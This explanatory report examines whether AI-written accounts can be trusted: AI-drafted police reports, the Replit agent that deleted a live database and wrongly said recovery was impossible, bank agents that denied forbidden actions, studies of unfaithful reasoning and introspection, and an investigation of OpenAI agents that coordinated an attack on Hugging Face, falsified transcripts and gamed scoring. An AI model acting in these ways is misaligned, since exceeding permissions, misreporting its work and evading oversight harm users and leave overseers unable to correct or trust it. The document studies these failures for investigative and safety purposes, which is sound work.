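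The last column needs some care because the judge counted an event as unsupported even if the recording supported it in part or left it uncertain, or if it was a duplicate. People labelled a sample of 100 events by the same rule and counted 25 as unsupported, but only 15 of those were plainly so. The judge agreed with them on 96 of the 100 events. It accepted only one of the 25 they had counted as unsupported, but with so few such events, its true rate of this mistake could be as high as one in five.

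The recordings aren't typical either. News outlets had published 24 of the 27, mostly because something serious had happened, and some had been edited. Ordinary traffic stops might be easier. Recordings full of shouting were the hardest for every system.

Police haven't used any of these systems for this purpose, and Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person verify every output before it enters a record. The start and end times would let a reviewer jump straight to the right ten seconds instead of watching for half an hour. But a claim with a time next to it looks as if someone has already checked it. The researchers didn't test what reviewers would do.

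### Two court orders in Arizona

In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner at the Maricopa County Superior Court, objected to a police report in a drunk driving case. He had to decide whether there was *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect had committed a crime. According to Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, a state trooper had reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests.

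The report ended with a notice that the trooper had used Truleo and that all facts came from the trooper's own account. Fenzel released the suspect and said that the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). The trooper's original account wasn't in the file, so Fenzel couldn't tell which statements the trooper had written and which the AI had. He left open whether the case could go ahead later.

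The second order concerned a domestic disturbance in the town of Gilbert, where an officer had used Draft One. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because, according to the narrative itself, the suspect had made no specific threats and hadn't moved towards the alleged victim. That reason had nothing to do with AI. Fenzel did find probable cause for two lesser charges, but wrote that the evidence carried limited weight because the report gave so little information about how much the AI had contributed.

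Gilbert police later told ABC15 that one of the victims said the suspect had held a knife in front of their face. If the narrative left that out, the police may have lost the felony charge because of the omission, but an officer could have made the same omission without any software. The first draft would help to show whether the officer or the software was responsible.

Fenzel complained that he couldn't judge where the statements in the two reports had come from, but he didn't say that any of them were false. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner at the court who had raised such concerns, so the two orders, which set no general rule, may reflect one person's view.

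The county's prosecutors had already drafted a longer notice for officers to use, which states that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. That may be true when an officer pastes finished notes into a chatbot. It is hard to see how an officer could honestly sign it for a narrative that Draft One wrote from a recording, because the software selected which facts to include before the officer saw the draft.

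### Keeping the first draft

Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* describes laws passed by two states. Utah requires police to disclose that they used generative AI in a report, and the officer must certify having checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure and a signature, and the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from.

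The Arizona cases suggest why disclosing the use of AI isn't enough. The trooper disclosed it, which led a reader to distrust the whole report with no way to find out which parts deserved distrust.

A defence lawyer who has the first draft can see what the officer changed. If the draft mentions threats and the final report doesn't, somebody probably checked. If the two texts are identical except for the time loop, the officer either found nothing wrong or didn't look, and the comparison can't show which. Only the recording shows whether the text is right, and the audit trail identifies which recording to watch.

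When the EFF examined Axon's Draft One in 2025, officers copied the AI's text into their own report system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Criminal Legal News reported that some departments couldn't say which of their reports had involved AI. Axon's defence is that police have never kept drafts, only the final report. That was reasonable when officers wrote every word of a draft, but the draft is now the best evidence of which words the AI wrote.

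Many of these reports will never be examined at trial. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports also influence plea bargains and sentences. A defendant may accept a plea bargain before anybody has compared the report with the footage.

### Writing as a check

A hostile lawyer may challenge a police report, but an outage review usually goes to colleagues who want to get on with their work. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argued in June 2026 that a wrong review, unlike wrong code, never fails a test. His other point is about the writer. He quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking," and argues that people believe they understand an event until they try to explain it in their own words.

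In the payment outage, for example, an engineer writing "the release caused the time-outs" by hand would want to add the times, look them up, and find before finishing the sentence that the time-outs came first. Someone who is given the same sentence already written has no reason to open the log.

Hochstein doubts that careful editing can make up for this. People ask for a draft to save effort, so he questions how much effort they will put into checking it. He objects to letting AI write the explanation, but not to having it collect the material for a report, which is tedious work.

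The police research supports him only in part. It shows that experienced readers miss things and that a reliable aid makes people less watchful. But none of these studies checked edited drafts and hand-written reports against the recordings and counted the errors left in each, so the hand-written reports may contain more errors.

That possibility has some support. The supervisors in the blind experiment would have approved only about 22 per cent of the reports that officers wrote without AI. Officers in Heber City say the software picks up details they might miss. In the Google study, edited AI drafts usually beat the human originals. And a company that has no time to write reviews by hand may learn more from an edited draft than from no review.

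The Google analysts who edited those drafts also had to learn about each incident before they saw the AI's version. That order may matter more than who writes the text. Before opening the draft, an engineer can write two sentences on what happened and why, with the times. This takes five minutes and keeps most of the thinking that Hochstein wants to protect. The ACLU of Missouri wants police officers to write their own account first too, to preserve their memory.

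If the engineer noted "limit cut at 14:01, time-outs from 14:03" and the draft gives release 212 as the cause, the engineer will see the disagreement and go back to the log. The method fails when the note and the draft contain the same mistake. An engineer who also suspected the release, and didn't look up the times, would open the draft, find the same explanation better written, and sign it.

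## Is an AI system's account of its own actions evidence of what it did?

The Replit agent that deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 also gave the first explanation of the incident. The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and had been building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had told it eleven times in capital letters to leave the code alone. Fortune (2025) reports that when he asked what had happened to his data, the agent admitted running commands without permission and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that the data could not be recovered.

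The agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had made this claim, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, but either way he got it back. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), said that a rollback includes "any database changes".

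The agent made several claims, and they fare very differently when compared with other sources:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that NDTV (2025) reproduces | Supported |
| It ignored an order to change nothing | Lemkin's description of his own instructions | Supported, if he describes them correctly |
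| It destroyed every version of the database | Lemkin got the data back | Contradicted |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days | Doubtful, unless the agent meant older work on the data |
| It panicked when database queries came back empty | None published | Unsupported |

SaaStr's review describes the false statement about recovery as deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That lack of access is enough to explain the error. An agent that can't look up whether a rollback will work has to guess, and in many stories about deleted databases the data is lost.

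Only the claim about panic gives a reason for the deletion. SaaStr's review repeats it as part of its own explanation, with "panicked" in quotation marks. A log could show that the deletion followed empty query results, but it couldn't show panic.

### The log, the reasoning and the explanation

An agent can leave three kinds of evidence about an action. The *log of actions* contains the commands the agent ran and their results. The *written reasoning* is text that many models produce before they act. The *explanation* is what the agent writes afterwards, when someone asks about the action.

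Suppose an agent had lowered the connection limit in the payment outage. The database's log would show the change at 14:01 under the agent's account. The agent's reasoning from 14:00 might read, "The database is overloaded, so I'll lower the limit to protect it." Its explanation from 15:00 might read, "I changed the limit without considering the traffic. I should have been more careful." Only the reasoning was written early enough to have influenced the change.

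A log's reliability depends on the software that writes it. Lemkin complained that the Replit agent had covered up faults with fake data and fake reports, and had filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people. A test report that an agent wrote is part of its account, even if it is stored with the real logs. The primary record is the testing program's output, saved where the agent can't edit it.

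### How an agent can explain an act it doesn't remember

When Lemkin asked the agent what it had done, the model received the conversation, ending with his question, and wrote a likely continuation. The conversation contained an order to change nothing, a destructive command and an angry customer. The model had presumably also learned from many accounts by engineers who had deleted the wrong database, which tend to describe panicking, losing months of work and taking full responsibility. A model can use this material to write a convincing apology regardless of what led to the command.

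An investigator can test how much the agent's explanation adds by giving the same conversation to a different model and asking it why "it" deleted the database. If the second model, which deleted nothing, gives the same reasons, a reader of the conversation could have supplied them too. The reasons may still be right, but the agent's explanation is no extra evidence for them.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. A model will usually give a number when asked for one, even if nothing inside it corresponds to the scale.

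The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often can't observe what caused their behaviour and give a plausible reason instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose between identical stockings and said they had chosen on quality.

A model may have an advantage over an outside reader while it continues the same conversation, because it can draw on internal values it computed for the earlier words. These may hold some trace of what led to the command. In a new session, or after the software has replaced a long conversation with a summary, the model has only the text.

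### Bank agents that denied what they had done

The Replit agent admitted the deletion, but *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes agents that broke a rule and then told the customer they hadn't. Huyut built a simulated bank with a 40-section manual and had four open models answer customers' requests in five software set-ups. Each combination of model and set-up handled 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 episodes. Every command took effect, including forbidden ones, and a program checked the executed actions and the messages sent for violations.

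The agents broke a rule in 287 episodes. Two model judges compared what the agents told customers with what the agents had done. In about 75 of these episodes (26.1 per cent), both judges found that the agent had denied the action it had taken.

In a typical case, a customer wanted to withdraw from a loan agreement after the 14-day limit. The agent processed the withdrawal, although the manual forbade it. The customer's next message, which Huyut had scripted in advance, asked for an exception. The agent replied that the period had expired and that it couldn't process the withdrawal.

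A reviewer who read only this reply would mark it correct, because the manual required a refusal and the agent refused for the right reason. The forbidden withdrawal appears only in the action log. Across the study, the agents broke a rule in 9.2 per cent of episodes. A reviewer who believed the 75 denials would find at most 212 violations, or 6.8 per cent of episodes, even if the messages showed all the others.

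Denials were most common, at 41.3 per cent of violations, in a set-up where the model wrote its list of actions and its message to the customer in a single reply. In several of these replies, the model listed the withdrawal based on its first date calculation, then corrected the calculation partway through the message. The message denies the withdrawal because it follows the corrected calculation.

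The 26.1 per cent figure is approximate. The scripted request for an exception assumes that the agent has refused, which may prompt a denial. Two of the four models tested also served as the judges, although Huyut coded 100 episodes himself without seeing their labels and mostly agreed with them. The models were of moderate size and ran with written reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for a bank that checks its agents by reading conversations.

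The opposite error was rare. A rule-based check found that only 0.1 per cent of episodes contained an explicit claim to have completed something the agent hadn't done. That won't hold for every agent, since Anthropic reported that Claude overstated its results to the attackers who used it in 2025.

In one set-up, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect. This cut violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent, but the share of loan withdrawals handled correctly stayed at 66.7 per cent, probably because the reviewer made the same mistake with the dates as the first copy. An agent that checks its own explanation could easily repeat its original mistake too.

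### Whether written reasoning discloses the influences

Written reasoning has the advantage that the agent produces it before anyone has accused it of anything. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how much such reasoning discloses by giving 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the study counted the hint as an influence, and a model judge checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

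In 10,276 cases of influence, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and bigger models weren't reliably better. The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Cases of influence | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
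| A data tag attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are the most relevant to incident work. An agent investigating an outage may have read a senior engineer's remark that the release was probably to blame, or may have blamed the release an hour earlier. In its reasoning, the agent could then argue at length that the release caused the outage, without mentioning the remark or its own earlier conclusion.

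The lowest figure may be too pessimistic, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Young also tried moving the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and the models switched to it in about 3 per cent of runs. With the earlier-conversation hint, they switched in about 11 per cent. If answers change roughly 3 per cent of the time anyway, the hint did not cause more than a quarter of those switches, and the models had no influence to acknowledge in them.

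The results also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the judge found acknowledgement in 68.3 per cent of cases, while a method that first searched for telltale words found it in 98.9 per cent. The judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, whereas a word search also counts reasoning that only mentions the professor.

A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but that may be too strong, since the prompt only asked them to select an option and a short answer has little room for disclosure. Either way, an investigator who has only the final answers will miss most of these influences.

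*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a colleague's remark makes an agent look at the release first, and the agent then finds real evidence against it. Reasoning that lists only this evidence omits the remark but may still correctly describe what decided the answer. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect.

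An investigator can test an influence that a model mentions in its reasoning, but the lack of a mention is little evidence that there was no influence. Training can make such omissions more likely. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide it.

### Whether models can report their internal states

An agent's later explanation of its actions would be stronger evidence if models could observe what happens inside them. This is hard to test by talking to a model, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so it can sound introspective whether or not it can observe itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an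 unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the right strength and place in the model. In some cases the model reported the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it, so it can't have inferred it from its own text. Lindsey takes this as evidence of a limited and very unreliable ability. He also warns that other details in the answers, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

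Another of his experiments is closer to an incident investigation. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the answer as intended. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier internal state and didn't only read the conversation. It also means that an experimenter could make the model claim a choice it had never made.

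*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives more favourable evidence from open models. At one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 per cent of planted concepts and never reported one when there was none. After the researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, it detected 63.8 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 7.3 per cent. They suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of their ability to detect planted concepts. If so, a model's "no" may partly be a result of that training.

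How the model is asked affects the results here too. When the researchers didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer concepts and gave more false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when a model was asked directly, planting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The paper still argues that models can detect such changes.

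With Gemma's original figures, a "yes" would be strong evidence of a planted concept, but a "no" would be almost no evidence against one. If the probability that a concept had been planted were 50 per cent, a "no" would lower it only to 47 per cent (0.892 / 1.892). None of these experiments tested whether a model can explain why it deleted a database, which is much harder than noticing a planted concept.

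### Using what the agent says

An agent's explanation is useful as a source of leads. Lemkin learned from the Replit agent's admission what had gone missing and had some reason to look at the agent's commands, and Replit could check the admission against the database. Before asking an agent why it acted, an investigator should ask for things the records can confirm, such as which commands it ran, in what order and on which database.

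An AI system's admissions need checking as much as its denials. The agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing this admission. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it.

An AI system's stated reasons for its actions are hypotheses that investigators can sometimes test by repeating the situation under controlled conditions. In the Replit case, they could compare how often the agent deletes data with and without empty query results. A difference would show that empty results can trigger the deletion, and calling this "panic" would not explain anything further.

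### Records to keep for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three groups of records: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools that the agent used. The questions in this table apply their list to the Replit case:

| Record | What it could answer |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including its standing instructions, the user's messages and tool results | Was the order to change nothing still in front of the model when it deleted the data? |
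| Reasoning, actions and replies, with times | Which command deleted the data, and did empty queries come just before it? |
| Logs of the software around the model | Did any check on dangerous commands run, and did it fail? |
| Model version and settings, such as the random seed | Can investigators run the same system again? |
| History of changes to the model and its software | Had an update altered the agent's behaviour? |
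| The agent's permissions and how it got them | Why could it write to the live database? |
| State of the database before, during and after | What did the agent delete, and which backups survived? |
| Instructions for the tools that the agent had available | Could it have known that a rollback would work? |

The first row is easy to overlook. Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, and a conversation that long may be too much for a model to read at once. If the software had dropped his order from the model's input, the agent's confession to ignoring it would be misleading, and the fault would lie partly in the software. Confirming this would require a copy of the exact input, because a transcript on the user's screen might not show what was dropped.

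Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report contain a redacted log and that the company keep the complete one for investigators who ask. The files also have to include the tools' own logs, whether people or other AI agents read them.

Without such records, outsiders can describe an incident but can't explain it. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public notices described the attack but, according to Ezell and colleagues, don't show why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. The first failure would call for marking more clearly where each piece of text comes from, and the second for blocking the action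 itself.

The Replit case has the same gap. Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", but none appears to be public. Replit did separate development databases from live ones, which should prevent a similar deletion, whatever caused this one. The claim that the agent panicked still rests on the agent's own account.

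## What happened when AI agents did most of the reading in a large investigation?

Outsiders couldn't explain the Replit deletion because they didn't have the records. A year later, three people investigating a much larger incident had more records than they could read, so they left most of the reading to AI agents.

The incident was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents coordinated on a message board while taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

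*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Two of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The material

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments, because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The entries made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages once reassembled. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and often ran to many millions of tokens.

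If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours. Three people working full time would need about 11 years.

The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to run "analysis agents", which often directed further agents of their own. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of model use for free, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so each investigator would have had to read more than 55 pages a day just to get through their output.

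Much of the work was twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. The model went through each transcript one section at a time, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up conclusions. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but only three to six were real. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the searches.

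The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked out most of those parts, and the rest were chosen at random. Reading a passage an agent picked out can show that the agent misdescribed it, but not what the agent overlooked elsewhere.

### Tracing messages to their writers

The investigators checked how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered by taking random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts in which agents had written them.

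On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their analysis agent tried to trace 100 messages to their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six, so the agent had missed half of these matches. OpenAI also repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

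On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for the board's name. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages:

| What the analysis agent found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The writer and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| The writer, but not the action | 6 |
| Neither | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in the same report adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

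Most of the missing actions fell in gaps in the transcripts. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's software environment reset. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of it. "Well over 95 per cent" is slightly generous, because with one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent.

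The test also depends on the analysis agent's matches being right. The investigators had told it to try creative methods if it failed at first, which reduces missed matches but makes false ones more likely. Because the sample came from one message board, it excludes any agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some messages in other places, though they think these were a small minority.

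The fuller data changed their understanding of the incident. They had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. They also discovered that the agents had falsified entries in some transcripts.

### Working out the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, so the investigators couldn't tell which agent had an idea first or how quickly others took it up.

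They reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to see a timestamp, for instance in a web server's reply. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100. Step 60 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. This method assumes that all steps take equally long, so it fails if one step ran a program for 20 minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Across about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so most of the tests covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

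The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen a clock, and the reconstructed times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between clock readings, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Ten is a small sample, and even if a fifth of all such estimates were badly wrong, ten random ones would all be fine about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The investigators warn that some times may be hours out near the start or end of a transcript, or where clock readings were rare.

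The timeline shows which afternoon the attack grew, but not always which of two agents acted first. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators suspect a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a false hit.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues disclose several errors that they took some time to notice. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A chart with missing data looks like any other chart, so somebody has to compare its total with the number of records.

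An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A later one, designed to find them, flagged 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators expect the true number to be somewhat higher.

Results could depend heavily on how a search defined the behaviour. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions, which also counted some other ways of deceiving the test's scoring program, gave around 50 per cent.

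One summary was misleading in a way that would be hard to catch. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with an innocuous description, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first one might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

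Checking each statement against the transcript might not have caught this, because the transcript does contain the innocuous description and the other agents did approve the change. A reviewer also has to compare the description with what the code did to see whether the description was honest.

### The model was also under investigation

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the analysis agents, had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI model had run the rest.

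A model that accepted certain reasons for joining an attack may accept them again when it reads about the attack. Some of the attacking agents had treated the message board as an authority they could consult instead of a person, and the second analysis agent likewise took the board's approval as a reason to worry less. One example can't prove that the shared model caused this, since a different model might have accepted the same reason. But agreement between two agents running on the same model is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

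The model could also have misled the investigators deliberately. In July it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was outside its task, and reading about this might have prompted it to side with those agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected one.

A lenient reader makes little difference to the number of messages on the board, because ordinary programs can count them. Leniency matters much more for the finding that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people, which rests mainly on how few examples GPT-5.6 Sol found. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their monitoring had found nothing notable so far, but they weren't independent either.

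A model from another developer could have provided a useful check by repeating the search on a random sample of transcripts. People could then have read the passages on which the two models disagreed. Running an open model on OpenAI's own computers would have kept the confidential material within the company.

### Could people have done better?

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. They also say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

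The first conclusion is a judgement, because nobody gave people the same tasks for comparison. It is convincing for the invented differences and the missing data, but less certain for the missed cases, since people who read transcripts for weeks also overlook things.

The second is clearly right for a complete reading, but people can answer some questions without one. To estimate what share of the agents joined the attack, they could take 100 random transcripts, search each for mentions of Hugging Face and read those passages. The estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true share.

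Sampling is unreliable for finding rare events. Suppose 5 of the 1,300 agents considered alerting a human. A random sample of 100 transcripts would miss all five about 67 per cent of the time. For rare events, it makes sense to have a model search every transcript and a person read every hit.

The time limit was also partly a choice. OpenAI had originally planned only two days on site, and the two extra visits greatly improved the report. A longer investigation with more people would still have needed AI agents, but people could have checked far more of the agents' work.

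### Finding out what a search missed

Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and other organisations have written a guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It recommends reading some logs by hand before building any automated search. A reviewer might read a mix of long and short transcripts, a mix of successes and failures, and any success that came suspiciously quickly.

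In their example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. The researchers read transcripts and found that some agents had refused to do the work. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had a model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts, the model's labels matched a researcher's 99.0 per cent of the time.

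But when the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the task couldn't be solved. The definition of a refusal hadn't mentioned this, so they changed the definition. A high score shows that the model agrees with the person who labelled the sample, but both may be using an incomplete definition.

The guide also recommends checking a sample of the transcripts that a search did not flag. Suppose a search flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts, all correctly. A person reads 60 of the 1,200 others and finds the behaviour in 3, or 5 per cent. The search has then missed about 60 cases (0.05 × 1,200) and found only 100 of about 160. With a sample this small, the number of missed cases could be from about 20 to 160. The METR and Redwood investigators came across missed cases but give no estimate of this kind.

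Some of Dubois and colleagues' other advice addresses errors like the ones they encountered. They recommend requiring a search to cite the passage behind each hit, because models sometimes report content that clearly isn't there. They also warn that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, and advise measuring this bias on the data in question.

### Tools that link findings to the logs

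*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI developers. The system uses different agents to propose explanations and to test them. Agents called scouts read a sample of transcripts and suggest patterns. Agents called investigators then each test one pattern on every transcript, and only confirmed patterns enter the report, with a count and a list of transcripts. One finding concerned 112 wrong answers for which an agent had used Python code. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing.

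A reviewer can check a count like this more easily than a general impression, by opening some of the 94 transcripts. But a model usually did the classifying, so a precise count can still be based on wrong labels.

The company tested whether the reports were useful by having software engineers use them to improve an agent that initially solved 27.0 per cent of a set of spreadsheet tasks. Six engineers used a report from the new system, and six used one from a simpler system. The agent's average score rose to 57.4 per cent in the first group and 43.2 per cent in the second. No group worked without a report, so the engineers' own skill may account for part of both gains. On a second, harder set of tasks, the difference between the groups was about two percentage points and could be due to chance.

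Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two systems about equally, but scored the new one slightly lower for correctness. The better results with spreadsheets therefore don't show that its statements were more accurate. Manglik and colleagues also tested the system only on transcripts short enough for the model to read at once, so the tests don't show whether it can handle longer ones, like many of those from the Hugging Face incident.

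*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and the software developer Meridian Labs that puts an agent's long run on a single timeline. The tool keeps recorded facts, such as when an agent started a helper agent, separate from labels for what the agent was doing. Ordinary programs extract the facts, and models add the labels. A reviewer can click on a label to see the passage it came from.

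They tried the tool on an agent that had generated about 13 million tokens while writing a research paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and gave the same label all five times for 82 per cent of them. The researchers point out that consistent labels can still be wrong. The main agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so this analysis had the same weakness as the one at OpenAI.

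Only two of the 580 outputs got the label "hypothesising". The agent may have come up with few ideas, but each output could have only one main label, so the count may also have missed ideas it had while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The same caution applies to the few examples of agents hiding from people at OpenAI.

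### The access investigators need

Better tools don't help with records that investigators never receive. In July 2026, METR published a list of what an independent inquiry into an AI agent's misbehaviour would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Here is how the access at OpenAI compared:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
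|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; how training led to the behaviour was outside the agreed scope |
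| Ideally, experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind, covering seven agreed questions and mostly a single week.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their findings. Readers can't check any of this against the transcripts, which remain private.

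Even limited access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Before the investigation, The Decoder described it as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. After studying the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already believed that their task was impossible, so a solution would have been of little use to them. Hugging Face's server logs could show what the agents did there, but were unlikely to show this motive.

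The investigators also think impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The direct test would be to run the same agents again on tasks they could solve. Nobody can do that for now, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and says even its own researchers can't use it.
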